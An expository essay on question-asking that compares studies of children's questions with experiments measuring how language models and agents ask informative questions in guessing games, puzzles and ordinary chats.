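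The infants may also have been asking the parent to fetch the toy, not to show them where it was, because the parent revealed its location and delivered it in a single movement. Gweon and Schulz studied a similar request for help in 16-month-olds who could not get a toy to work. The infants asked for help more often when the problem was probably something they were doing than when it was probably a fault in the toy. Researchers could distinguish asking for a toy from asking where it is by having the parent name a box and leave the infant to choose it. Even then, the infants' requests would not be spontaneous questions, because the experimenters had taught them to ask.

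### From "what" to "why"

Children's questions are easier to interpret once they can talk. Until about two and a half, children ask mostly about names, places, functions and actions. ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* gives the examples "What's that?" and "Where is my ball?". They then start to ask "how" and "why" as well, and by age three about a quarter of their questions are requests for explanations. One child asked why butter doesn't stay on top of hot toast, and another asked how God put flesh on people.

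Much of this evidence comes from the psychologist Michelle Chouinard. In *Children's questions* (2007), she analysed every question in recordings of four children, made when they were between 14 months and just over five years old. She also had 68 parents keep diaries of questions from children aged one to five. The diaries included gestures and sounds that younger children used to get information.

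Researchers often cite Chouinard for the claim that children ask 76 information-seeking questions an hour, but they disagree about what the number describes. Wong, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Young Children's Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms*, say it comes from parents' diaries and conversations at home between the ages of one and five. Lazaroff and Vlach (2022), in *What makes this a wug?*, say children reach this rate by preschool age. *Children and adults questions matter for cognitive development* (Cambridge University Press, 2020) puts the preschool rate at about 72, and *Questions and some answers about young children's questions* cites Chouinard for rates that sometimes exceed 100.

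The figure of 76 questions an hour probably comes from the recordings. Chouinard used the diaries to collect rare but memorable questions from many families, and a parent could hardly write down more than one question a minute while also answering them. ASCD's estimate of about 25 requests for explanation an hour also rests on the four recorded children. If the figure of 76 does come from the recordings, it is an average for four children while they were talking with adults, so multiplying it by a child's waking hours would not give a reliable daily total.

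The rates above 100 may include questions that did not seek information, such as those asked only to keep a conversation going. If so, at most about three-quarters of the children's questions sought information.

Even a very high rate of question-asking would be weak evidence of curiosity. According to Wong and colleagues, preschoolers often ask just "why?" without saying what they want explained. A child could learn to say this after every adult remark because it reliably gets another remark. How the child uses the reply is better evidence.

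### Good answers and bad ones

Lazaroff and Vlach report that children in everyday settings get answers to only about 71% of their questions. How children react when they don't get an answer can show whether they wanted one. Chouinard found that the recorded children kept asking when they got an uninformative response. This suggests that they wanted information, since any friendly response should have been enough if they had wanted only attention.

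In 2009, the psychologists Brandy Frazier, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman published a study comparing how children react to different replies to their questions. In the laboratory part, which Live Science describes, adults presented 42 children aged three to five with oddities such as a box of crayons that were all red, a puzzle with a piece that did not fit, and a story about a boy who poured orange juice on his cereal. When the children asked why the boy had done it, the adult either explained that he had thought there was milk in the pitcher or remarked that she liked to put milk on her own cereal.

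Children's questions received two kinds of friendly, relevant reply, one that gave an explanation and one that did not. Children agreed with explanations nearly 30% of the time and with other replies less than 13% of the time. They repeated their question after more than 20% of the replies without an explanation, but after only 1% of explanations. Some children who got no explanation offered one of their own.

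These reactions are stronger evidence than the original "why?" because the child could not have prepared them in advance. A child can copy "Why did he do that?" from an adult and say it whenever something looks odd. But to react differently to the two replies, the child has to compare each one with the question and notice whether it helps. A child who supplies an explanation also shows what sort of answer would have been acceptable. And a child who asks again after hearing about the adult's breakfast, but moves on after hearing about the pitcher, is unlikely to be asking for attention.

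This evidence is better for children in general than for any particular child. Asking again is good evidence that a child wants an answer, but most children did not repeat the question even after an unhelpful reply. They may have been too polite to ask again or distracted by the crayons, so not repeating the question is poor evidence that a child didn't want an answer.

Corriveau and Kurkul (2015) discuss evidence that preschool children prefer to learn from people whose explanations are not circular. A circular explanation, such as "it rains because water falls from the sky", has the right form but explains nothing. The children must therefore be sensitive to more than the word "because", although they may still accept many bad explanations. This counts against the sceptical suggestion that children have only learned to expect replies with a certain form, and treat "because" as a sign to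 stop asking.

Children's reactions to answers can also show what they meant by a vague question. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children who asked "What is it?" about an unfamiliar object were more often satisfied when they heard what it was for than when they heard its name. A researcher who recorded only the words might have wrongly assumed that the children wanted the name.

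Children may also remember satisfying answers longer. In *Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations*, Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2016) gave 69 four- and five-year-olds replies of different quality. The children were again dissatisfied when they asked for an explanation and didn't get one, and, as the title suggests, they remembered the explanations they liked.

These experiments gave the children no problem to solve, so they do not show that asking helps a child to solve one. Chouinard therefore asked 67 four-year-olds to work out which of two items was in a box, and let half of them ask questions. The children who could ask were significantly more likely to identify the item. They had to think of a question that would distinguish the two items, understand the answer and apply it to their choice. They were just as likely to ask questions that used what they knew about the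 items, such as "Does it purr?", as questions about appearance, such as "Is it purple?".

Real objects seem to prompt deeper questions too. Chouinard also followed 112 parents and children around one of three zoos: one with live animals, one with drawings and one with three-dimensional replicas. The children asked fewer deep questions about the drawings and replicas than about the live animals. Researchers who use pictures in the laboratory may therefore underestimate what children want to know.

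### Choosing whom to ask

Children can use a person's past answers to decide whether that person is worth asking. In a common type of experiment, a child hears one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The child then often prefers to learn about something new from the adult who was right.

Wong and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Candice Mills and colleagues let children aged three to five question two puppets. Even the three-year-olds asked a knowledgeable puppet more questions than an ignorant one. When the alternative was a puppet that guessed wrongly, only the five-year-olds favoured the knowledgeable one.

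Sixteen-month-olds already point less for an adult who gets names wrong, but their task was easier than the older children's. The infants met only one adult and needed only to lose interest in her, while the older children had to compare two sources that both gave answers and remember that one was unreliable. It is also easier to reject someone who calls a familiar object by the wrong name than someone who makes a plausible guess about something the child doesn't know.

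Wong and colleagues checked whether children are also selective about whom they question when nobody has arranged the choice. They recorded 30 children aged three to six during free play at American preschools, in 40-minute sessions, and analysed 2,875 utterances. Questions made up a larger share of what the children said to adults than to other children or themselves. The difference was especially clear for questions aimed at learning something, as opposed to those that only clarify what someone has said, such as "What do you mean?"

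The children may have favoured adults because they thought adults knew more. But adults are probably also more patient and more likely to answer, so children could have come to favour them without thinking about knowledge. The puppets are better evidence here because the experimenters controlled how much each one knew. The classroom recordings show that children choose whom to ask without an experimenter's encouragement.

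### Must a child know that it doesn't know?

In *Trusting What You're Told*, the psychologist Paul Harris (2012) argues that children must "recognize their ignorance" to ask a question. He thinks a child who asks "What's this called?" can imagine that the object has a name without knowing the name, and expects the other person to supply it.

Carruthers can accept that the child expects there to be a name. But in *Questions in Development* he treats toddlers' questions much as he treats monkeys' searches, and denies that toddlers must think about their own ignorance to ask them.

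Toddlers' behavior when they don't know an answer gives some support to Harris's view. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that recorded 64 American children every four months from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to signal that they didn't know something, and almost half had done so by 42 months. They began to say "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months. So children start to express ignorance at about the same time as they start to use question words.

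Three-year-olds are bad at describing what they know. They can report complete knowledge or complete ignorance, but many have trouble with partial ignorance until they reach school age. Kim and colleagues (2016) found in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* that three- and four-year-olds overstated their knowledge when an experimenter asked what they knew. When they had to inform someone else, they conveyed their ignorance more accurately, by declining to say anything or making an uncertain gesture.

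Harris could say that children are aware of their ignorance in conversation before they can describe it when asked directly. Carruthers could say that children just learn to shrug when someone wants an answer and none comes to mind. Both readings fit the results, so it is safer not to treat a two-year-old's "What's that?" as evidence of metacognition.

Follow-up questions don't show whether a child is aware of its own ignorance either. A child who rejects the remark about milk may be thinking "I still don't know why he did that". It may equally be wondering why the boy used orange juice, without thinking about itself at all. The child's persistence is good evidence that it wants an explanation and can recognise one, but that is consistent with both possibilities.

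### Communities where children seldom ask "why"

Most of the children in these studies grew up in Western societies. *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe, 2013) examined everyday speech from four other communities: the Garifuna in Belize, the Logoli in Kenya, the Newars in Nepal and Samoans in American Samoa. Researchers had recorded the speech of 96 children in 1978 and 1979, with twelve three-year-olds and twelve five-year-olds in each community. "Why" questions were far rarer among these children than in Western samples.

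The children surely understood that things have causes. They may have had less reason to expect an explanation from adults, or have learned that a child should not demand one. They may also have found things out in other ways, such as by watching people work. Butler, Ronfard and Corriveau note in *Questions about Questions* that Gauvain and Munroe treat asking as one of several strategies children use to get information. If Carruthers is right that children learn to ask partly because asking has worked, a child who seldom gets an explanation should come to ask "why" less often, however curious the child is.

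Children in Western countries also sometimes ask no questions. Lazaroff and Vlach showed children aged four to ten drawings of invented objects and told them to ask any three questions about each one. Most of the children came from well-off American families. Ten of the 56 asked nothing, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. These children may have been shy, or found it strange to question an adult who wasn't going to answer, but they could presumably understand a question.

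Asking few questions is therefore poor evidence that a child doesn't understand, unless a researcher also checks whether the child can use answers they haven't asked for. The same is true of an ape's silence. The researcher could give a quiet child some good explanations and some circular ones, and see which the child remembers or uses.

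## How to choose a question that helps

The four-year-olds in Chouinard's box experiment had only two items to tell apart, so any question with a different answer for each item was enough. When there are more possibilities, some questions help much more than others. Suppose a friend is thinking of one of 16 animals, four of which are birds. "Is it the owl?" and "Is it a bird?" are both sensible questions. A "yes" to the first would end the game, but a "no" is much more likely and still leaves 15 animals. Comparing the two questions requires weighing how likely each answer is against how many animals it would rule out.

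### Counting in bits

Information theory does this by measuring uncertainty as entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is:

H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. When all the possibilities are equally likely, it is the number of times you must halve the list to leave one item. The uncertainty is therefore 4 bits for sixteen equally likely animals and 3 bits for eight.

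The expected information gain of a question is the average amount, in bits, by which its answer will reduce uncertainty. It equals the current entropy minus the average entropy remaining after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. If eight of the 16 animals live in water, either answer to "Does it live in water?" leaves eight animals. Uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 3, a gain of 1 bit.

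"Is it the owl?" has a 1 in 16 chance of a "yes", which would leave no uncertainty, and a 15 in 16 chance of a "no", which would leave 15 animals, or about 3.91 bits. The average uncertainty left is 15/16 × 3.91, or about 3.66 bits, so the expected gain is only about 0.34 bits. "Is it a bird?" is in between, with an expected gain of 0.81 bits. Halving the list each time finds the animal in four questions, while naming animals one by one takes more than eight on average.

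Now suppose the friend loves owls, so the owl has a probability of 0.6 and the other 15 animals share the remaining 0.4 equally.

| Question | All 16 animals equally likely | Owl has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the owl?" | 0.34 bits | 0.97 bits |
| A question that fits the owl and seven other animals | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |

Splitting the animals eight and eight is now a worse first question than asking whether the animal is the owl, because the answer is about 79% likely to be "yes" and so the asker learns less from it. The asker learns most from a truthfully answered yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and asking about the owl comes closest to that. Someone who starts with the owl and then halves the remaining animals each time will need about 2.6 questions on average, compared with four for someone who ignores the odds.

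The best question therefore depends on what the asker thinks is likely. An onlooker who didn't know that the friend loves owls would think "Is it the owl?" was a poor first question. Researchers who score questions can have the same problem, so they usually try to set the odds themselves and make sure the player knows them.

Expected information gain also differs from a curiosity reward for prediction errors. An agent could keep earning that reward by tossing a coin, but the expected information gain here would be zero because the tosses are unrelated to which animal the friend chose.

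### Twenty questions with children

Psychologists have used versions of twenty questions with children since the 1960s. The child sees a set of pictures and tries to identify one picture, or one kind, in as few yes-or-no questions as possible. Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues (2021) review the results in *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?*. In a 1982 study, about 95% of preschoolers' questions, 90% of first graders' and 83% of second graders' named a single object. In other studies, about 80% of questions were about features that several objects shared by fifth grade, around age ten, and that percentage kept rising into adulthood.

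Naming single objects isn't always a mistake, as the owl example shows, and children seem to understand this quite early. Seven-year-olds name one possibility more often when it is much likelier than the rest, and ask about a shared feature more often when all the possibilities are equally likely. Even five-year-olds change the type of question they ask depending on which is more informative. They can also pick the better of two questions someone else has thought of, about two years before they reliably come up with good ones themselves.

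Ruggeri and colleagues studied the years in between with 125 children aged four to six. Each child saw 16 toy-like monsters on cards and had to find out which kind made a music machine play. Half of the monsters were dotted and half were plain. Each half had two body shapes of its own, and each shape came in two colours of its own, with two monsters of each colour. The solution could be any one of the two patterns, four shapes or eight colours, making 14 possibilities. The experimenter could answer "yes", "no" or "some", but always said "no" so that no child could win by a lucky guess. Children had to give up a token for each question and could trade each token they kept for a sticker.

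Asking first about the dotted monsters gains about 1.30 bits by the researchers' formula, while asking about one colour gains about 0.75. The gain can exceed 1 bit because there are three possible answers. Most of the younger children still asked about colours. These questions made up 85% of those asked by four-year-olds, 68% by five-year-olds and 61% by six-year-olds.

The experimenter first gave some of the children a list of the patterns, shapes and colours that might matter. These children asked fewer colour questions (62% compared with 78%) and needed fewer questions overall. So part of the difficulty is thinking of features to ask about. But even with the list, most children did not use the best strategy, which was to start with the pattern, so they may also have had trouble seeing which features would rule out the most possibilities.

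Young children can search inefficiently even when they don't have to put their questions into words. In *Preschoolers' information search strategies* (Chai, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 67 children aged four to six had to work out which kind of thing lived on an imaginary planet. They pointed at pictures of animals and plants one at a time to learn whether each was found there. They needed 10.75 queries on average, compared with 7.44 for a program that chose pictures at random and 4.44 for one that chose the most informative picture each time.

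The children did worse than chance largely because they kept making queries after only one possibility was left. More than three-quarters of them did this, while the programs stopped at that point. Without these extra queries, the children's average falls to 6.28, which is better than the random program's. Leaving out earlier queries whose answers the child could have inferred lowers it further to 4.03, about as good as the optimal program's.

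That last comparison overstates how well the children did. Removing the useless queries brings the random program's count down to 4.61, so the corrected count barely separates random choice from the best possible choice. The 6.28 figure is more informative, and suggests that preschoolers keep some track of what they have ruled out. They may have kept asking because they were unsure, liked hearing that they were right, or were enjoying the game with the experimenter. Chai and colleagues point out that a four-year-old has little reason to care about efficiency.

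### Reusing old questions

A child can form a new question by adapting a familiar one. A child who has heard "What sound does a cow make?" can ask the same thing about an ostrich. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis, 2025) cites an analysis of 333 questions from two children aged two to three. About 90% of the questions were small edits of something the child had already said or heard.

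In their own experiments, they showed three monsters to adults and to children aged five to ten. Clouds hid some of the monsters' heads and legs. Heads were round or square, and each monster had one, two or three legs. Players could ask one question with a one-word answer, such as "How many legs does the red monster have?", and then moved on to a new set.

In the first experiment, with 98 children and 36 adults, the children's questions had an average expected gain of 1.06 bits and the adults' 1.16. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both averages were far below the theoretical maximum of 3.71 bits, which would require a question whose answer revealed everything. The best question anyone asked about each set gained 1.82 bits on average. Children reused the form of one of their own earlier questions on 41% of the trials where they could, and adults on 24%.

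Liquin and colleagues credit the design of the game, rather than reuse, with letting the children keep up with the adults. Players could ask only one question per set, so they could not lose marks by asking more after they had the answer. Naming a single possibility was also hard, because it meant describing the heads and legs of all three monsters.

The second experiment tested reuse directly. Some players first watched a person ask a question, such as "How many monsters have a square head?", while others did not. Players who had watched then asked slightly better questions, by about 0.10 bits, and the improvement came entirely from those who reused the question they had heard. Children and adults both reused it mainly where it was informative. Reuse helped both groups, but adults' questions were now better than children's by 0.30 bits.

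### Language models at guessing games

The same games work well for testing language models, since a researcher can list the possibilities and score every question. But they don't show whether a model would ask questions spontaneously, because the rules require it to ask.

Some prompts also tell the model how to ask. One in *Game of Thought* (2026) instructs the model to write questions that divide the items into "yes" and "no" groups whose sizes differ by at most one. A model that follows this instruction will ask excellent questions when all the items are equally likely, but the prompt writer supplied the strategy.

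Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, gave a milder hint, telling models to aim to rule out roughly half of the possibilities. The models had up to 30 questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. Identifying one city among 40 takes 5.32 bits of information, so five or six perfect questions would be enough. A second model answered the questions, and a third crossed cities off a list. The questioning model could see this list in one version of the game and had to rely on the conversation in the other.

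Without the list, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, won 8% of its games when it had to reply immediately. When it could first reason step by step, it won 94%, and its average gain per question rose from 0.17 to 0.41 bits. A larger version of Qwen that could both reason and see the list gained 0.78 bits per question and won every game, in about seven turns.

In the games that Qwen3-8B lost without reasoning or the list, its questions gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify the city. The model that was crossing off cities had therefore usually narrowed them down to one or two, but Qwen3-8B still could not name the city.

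Pedrozo and colleagues also looked at the questions that the models considered but did not ask, and found that the models chose the best candidate only 19% to 36% of the time. Their other choices were not necessarily bad, because the measure depends on which city was the answer and so must reward long shots that happened to succeed. The best candidates gained as much as 1.40 bits on average, whereas the expected gain from a yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit.

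Better questions generally go with shorter games. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where models tried to identify an object with questions of any form, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain went with a 43% drop in expected game length. But a good question helps little if the player can't work out what the answer implies. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models whose questions were about equally informative won twenty questions at considerably different rates. When the researchers gave several models the same finished conversation and asked for the object, some identified it much more reliably than others.

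### Battleship, with and without a calculator

The best comparison between models and people comes from *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the game Battleship so that two players work together. The captain sees a grid of 64 squares with four hidden ships and can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question. The spotter sees the whole board and answers the questions. A captain may fire up to 40 times and ask up to 15 questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and three language models then played as captains on the same boards.

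Since spotters sometimes make mistakes, the researchers used a version of expected information gain that allows for wrong answers:

gain = h(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − h(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", ε is the probability that the spotter answers wrongly, and h(x) is the entropy of an answer that is "yes" with probability x. The first term is the uncertainty about what the spotter will say, and the second is the part of that uncertainty due to the spotter's errors. When ε is 0.1, even the best possible question gains only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

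The researchers also built a helper program that makes this calculation during the game. It keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything the captain has learned so far. The language model suggests several questions, and each becomes a few lines of code that the program runs on every board in the sample. A question is good if the code returns "yes" for about half the boards, so the program picks the question that comes closest to half. A fuller version also chooses where to fire and when to stop asking.

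| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Questions that gained nothing | Targeting score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, program picks questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout, fuller program | 0.490 | 0% | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, program picks questions | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
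| GPT-4o, fuller program | 0.513 | 0% | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, program picks questions | 0.499 | 0% | 0.698 |

Without the program, GPT-5 asked clearly more informative questions than people did, while the two weaker models asked less informative ones. When the program chose among Llama-4-Scout's suggestions, the model's questions went from well below the human average to well above it. The language model hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the program's record of which boards were still possible.

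Better questions alone hardly improved the weaker models' aim. Their scores rose sharply only when the program also chose where to fire. A program that asked no questions and always fired at the square most likely to be a hit, given its earlier shots, scored 0.614, almost the same as people. Success at the game is therefore a poor measure of how well a player asks questions. Huang and colleagues report a similar problem with a medical test, on which one model got roughly 60% to 70% of the answers right from the initial, incomplete information.

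People's lower score for information is compatible with understanding the game. They asked fewer useless questions than either of the weaker models. Some used their questions to joke with or encourage their partners, and people also tend to prefer questions whose answers are easy to use. One player asked "Is orange vert?", meaning whether the orange ship was vertical. The question was worth 0.52 bits, nearly the maximum, but its answer doesn't directly tell the captain where to fire.

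Grand and colleagues repeated the test with the game Guess Who?, in which the player had eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. GPT-4o won 62% of games on its own, 73% when the program chose its questions and 90% when the program also made the final guess. Llama-4-Scout won 30%, 45% and 72% under the same three conditions.

### Finding the missing fact

In a guessing game, the player knows the possibilities, but someone solving a problem with a missing fact first has to work out which fact is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) turns this into a multiple-choice test. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver has to say how many she has now. The right question is how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate doesn't help, because the problem already includes that number.

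The test included school arithmetic, logic puzzles and planning problems with stacks of blocks. In every problem that needed a question, learning one missing fact would settle the answer. The best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time in arithmetic. In logic, where the rules took the form "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", the best score was about 50%, and in planning it was 47%.

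These low scores don't seem to come from an inability to solve the puzzles. Li and colleagues rescored the models on only the logic problems the models had solved in at least one complete version, and the results hardly changed. A true-or-false puzzle is easy to get right by luck, which weakens this check. But Huang and colleagues found that models could solve such puzzles when given all the missing facts.

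Huang and colleagues' test, from August 2026, is harder and covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It removes up to four facts from each problem. The older arithmetic problems, when written as equations, are now too easy to be of much use, even with several quantities missing, but the logic puzzles are still hard enough to be useful. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20%. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. Stronger models now exist and may well do better.

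Naming all the missing facts in advance is harder than asking for them one at a time. Models often did better when they could spread the same number of questions over more turns, presumably because each answer could guide the next question. On the logic puzzles, models that asked for an unhelpful fact first and a helpful one second still got enough information almost as often as models that asked for a helpful one first.

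In problems based on medical guidelines, order can also matter because one answer often determines which question makes sense next. For example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic affects which examination a doctor should do. Models that asked for the right facts in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they eventually had every fact they needed.

### What a good question is evidence of

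The same question can provide a full bit of information at one point in a game and none two answers later, so a player who keeps asking informative questions must rely on something that keeps track of the remaining possibilities. One good question is much weaker evidence of such tracking, because "Is it alive?" is a reasonable way to start almost any game of twenty questions, and a player could have memorised it.

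Liquin and colleagues checked for all-purpose questions of this kind by randomly reassigning the questions people had asked about one set of monsters to other sets, 1,000 times. Shuffling lowered the average information gain every time, for both children and adults, so the players had evidently fitted their questions to what was still hidden. The same method would work on a model's questions.

The player asking the questions may not be the one keeping track of the remaining possibilities. In Battleship, the helper program did much of this work for Llama-4-Scout, and in some of the city games the player could read the remaining cities off a list. Someone who saw only the questions could not tell whether the model had worked everything out itself. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the helper or the list and see how much worse the questions became.

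Nor does keeping track require much understanding. A short program can play twenty questions perfectly well if someone gives it a table of objects and their features:

1. For each feature, count how many of the remaining objects have it.
2. Ask about the feature whose count is closest to half.
3. Cross out every object that does not fit the answer.
4. Repeat until one object is left, and print its name.

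If the table holds 16 equally likely objects and four yes-or-no features that distinguish them all, the program will find any object in four questions. It doesn't use the meanings of the words, so it would make the same choices if every word in the table were replaced with a number. It would also print its first question even if nobody were there to answer. A slightly longer version could store a probability for each object and add up probabilities instead of counting objects. It would then ask about the owl first if the owl were likely enough.

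Programs like this do better than some much more capable askers. The program Chai and colleagues used as a standard needed fewer than half as many queries as the preschoolers, who knew far more about animals and plants. On the QuestBench logic puzzles, a routine that simply searched through chains of rules up to ten steps long found the right question 99.8% of the time, while the best language model found it about half the time.

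The short program carries out two of the five steps in asking, choosing what to ask and using the answer. It also registers a kind of gap, since its list contains more than one object. But the list describes the objects, not the program's own ignorance, so even a perfect series of questions is not evidence of metacognition. Nor is it evidence of wanting to know, since the program asks only because it is programmed to.

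The program also needs someone else to supply the table. Grand and colleagues could write rules for generating Battleship boards by hand, but they note that in more general settings a system might have to learn what the possible situations are. A child who asks where the bathwater goes has no list of places to choose from. Unlike the short program, an asker that can work out the possibilities in an unfamiliar situation and then ask a question that separates them must know something about that situation.

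## When language models ask questions

The rules of a guessing game force a language model to ask questions. In ordinary use it can answer instead, and whether it asks depends on its training, its instructions and what the user has written. How spontaneous a question is depends on how much each of these contributed to it.

### How training and instructions lead to questions

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, choosing one and adding it to the text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, in which questions turn up in fairly predictable places. When a customer asks a restaurant for a table, the reply is often "For how many people?" A model that has learned this pattern will tend to produce the same question when someone asks it for a table. It may also represent that the number of diners is missing, but the question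 alone doesn't show that it does.

Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. In one common method, people compare possible replies to a message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages questions. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess, to a question that hasn't yet produced an answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4 and Gemini were each given an ambiguous question about football, and both assumed one meaning of the word without asking.

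*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) gives this suspicion some support. In an experiment, fifty participants in the United States compared three replies to the same message: a direct answer, a routine question about the task or whether to continue, and a question meant to encourage further thought. They most often preferred the direct answer, although they were more likely to say that the thought-provoking question made them want to keep exploring. A model trained on their preferences would presumably learn to answer rather than ask.

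Zhang and colleagues address this by letting the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Suppose ten people type the same ambiguous question, six meaning one thing and four another. A direct answer to the more common meaning satisfies six of them, while a clarifying question followed by the right answer for each person satisfies all ten, so training favours the question. If all ten mean the same thing, both approaches satisfy everyone, and the method favours the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

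Zhang and colleagues tried this on three small open models, with simulated users in place of people. The models' answers matched users' expectations 4 to 5% better than those of models trained on preferences about single replies. The method also improved judgements about when to ask by 3%. These gains are modest and don't show how much single-reply training has suppressed questions in commercial models. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends this idea by comparing whole conversations, so that training can reward an early question that helps several turns later.

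Instructions can have a much larger effect. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long experiment with 13 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running code or posting messages. Text files described each agent's personality and rules, and the researchers varied the personality, the rules or the underlying model. They then divided the number of question marks in each agent's posts and comments by the number of sentences.

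| What the researchers varied | Setting | Question marks per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Gemini 2.5 Flash, default files) | Default | 7.8 |
| Personality | Argumentative | 23.4 |
| Personality | Explains at length | 6.2 |
| Personality | Agreeable and reserved | 4.8 |
| Personality | Speaks rarely and with certainty | 0 |
| Rules | Acts freely, keeps its memory | 18.6 |
| Rules | Acts freely, no memory | 5.1 |
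| Rules | Checks each action first, keeps its memory | 5.0 |
| Rules | Checks each action first, no memory | 5.3 |
| Model | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2.6 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 0 |

Rewriting one personality file moved the same model from no questions to nearly one for every four sentences. The argumentative agent also used the most phrases of disagreement, so many of its questions may have been challenges rather than requests for information. Each setting had only one agent, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. Gemini is also hard to compare with the other models because its agent was told in its regular prompt to act according to its personality file, while the other four agents were told only to engage with the platform.

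Instructions can also cover when to ask questions. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. Its default personality file includes an instruction to "Be resourceful before asking" and look for the answer first, and another to ask when in doubt about an action that affects the outside world. An agent that follows both instructions will ask fewer questions about facts and more about permission.

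### What chatbots ask in ordinary conversations

For their main study, Borah and colleagues searched existing conversation logs from four public collections (WildChat, OASST1, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT), using simple rules to pick out anything in the assistant's replies that looked like a question. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then used the user's message and the assistant's full reply to classify whether each candidate was really a question to the user and, if so, what type.

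The researchers defined six "curiosity-oriented" types of question. These cover missing knowledge ("What problem does it solve?"), causes, further possibilities, the user's own assumptions, other people's viewpoints and imagined changes to a situation. Questions that only help with the task ("What topic should this be about?") or keep the conversation going ("Would you like me to continue?") belong to other types. The researchers put intrusive and leading questions in a separate category.

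Three people checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 260 candidates. They agreed with the model 87% of the time about whether a candidate was a real question to the user, and 92% of the time about whether it was curiosity-oriented. On the 20 candidates that all three people labelled, they agreed with each other 82% and 80% of the time, respectively. The model's labels therefore seem usable, although 20 candidates are too few to show how consistently people apply these categories.

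Borah and colleagues report that 17 to 28% of questions were curiosity-oriented. Shares calculated from their counts show that the figure depends on how a question is defined.

| Collection | Candidate questions | Really addressed to the user | Curiosity-oriented, as a share of candidates | Curiosity-oriented, as a share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 67% | 26% | 39% |
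| OASST1 | 3,704 | 84% | 24% | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 79% | 17% | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 76% | 22% | 29% |

Many of the rejected candidates came from scripts, quizzes, interview templates and other writing that users had requested. A model writing a quiz produces questions because quizzes contain them, so those questions are not a sign that it wants to know the answers. When these are excluded, curiosity-oriented questions make up a larger share than the headline figure, but still a minority.

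How often the assistant's questions were curiosity-oriented depended heavily on what the user had just written. In WildChat, the share was about 70% after a user's argument or piece of reasoning and about 57% after a "why" or "how" question. The assistant's questions may have been unscripted, but the user's message had often influenced their tone. Questions about missing knowledge, causes and further possibilities were the most common, and questions about the user's assumptions or other people's viewpoints were rarer.

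The researchers' categories also don't separate requests for information from other questions. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curiosity-oriented, although a good tutor might ask it purely for the pupil's benefit. "What topic should this be about?" doesn't count, even when an assistant needs the answer to write an essay. Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" as a name for observable behaviour and make no claim about what goes on inside a model.

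The curiosity-oriented label can't establish what produced a question. In the OASST1 collection, human volunteers wrote the assistant's replies, and 28% of their real questions were curiosity-oriented, well within the range for the three collections of model-written replies. The volunteers and the models were having different conversations, so this isn't a fair comparison, but the share of curious-looking questions evidently doesn't distinguish people from models.

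The models named in the logs are also old. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and most date from around 2023. Excluding problematic and unclear cases, the share of curiosity-oriented questions ranged from 20% for a small Llama 2 model to 54% for GPT-4. The models had different users and topics, so these figures are not a ranking, and current models may ask quite different questions.

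### Agents with incomplete instructions

Users often leave out an important detail when they ask an agent to do something. The agent can then guess, look for the detail itself, or ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested language-model agents on incomplete versions of tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user about an incomplete task, they got vital information and performed up to 74% better than when they worked alone.

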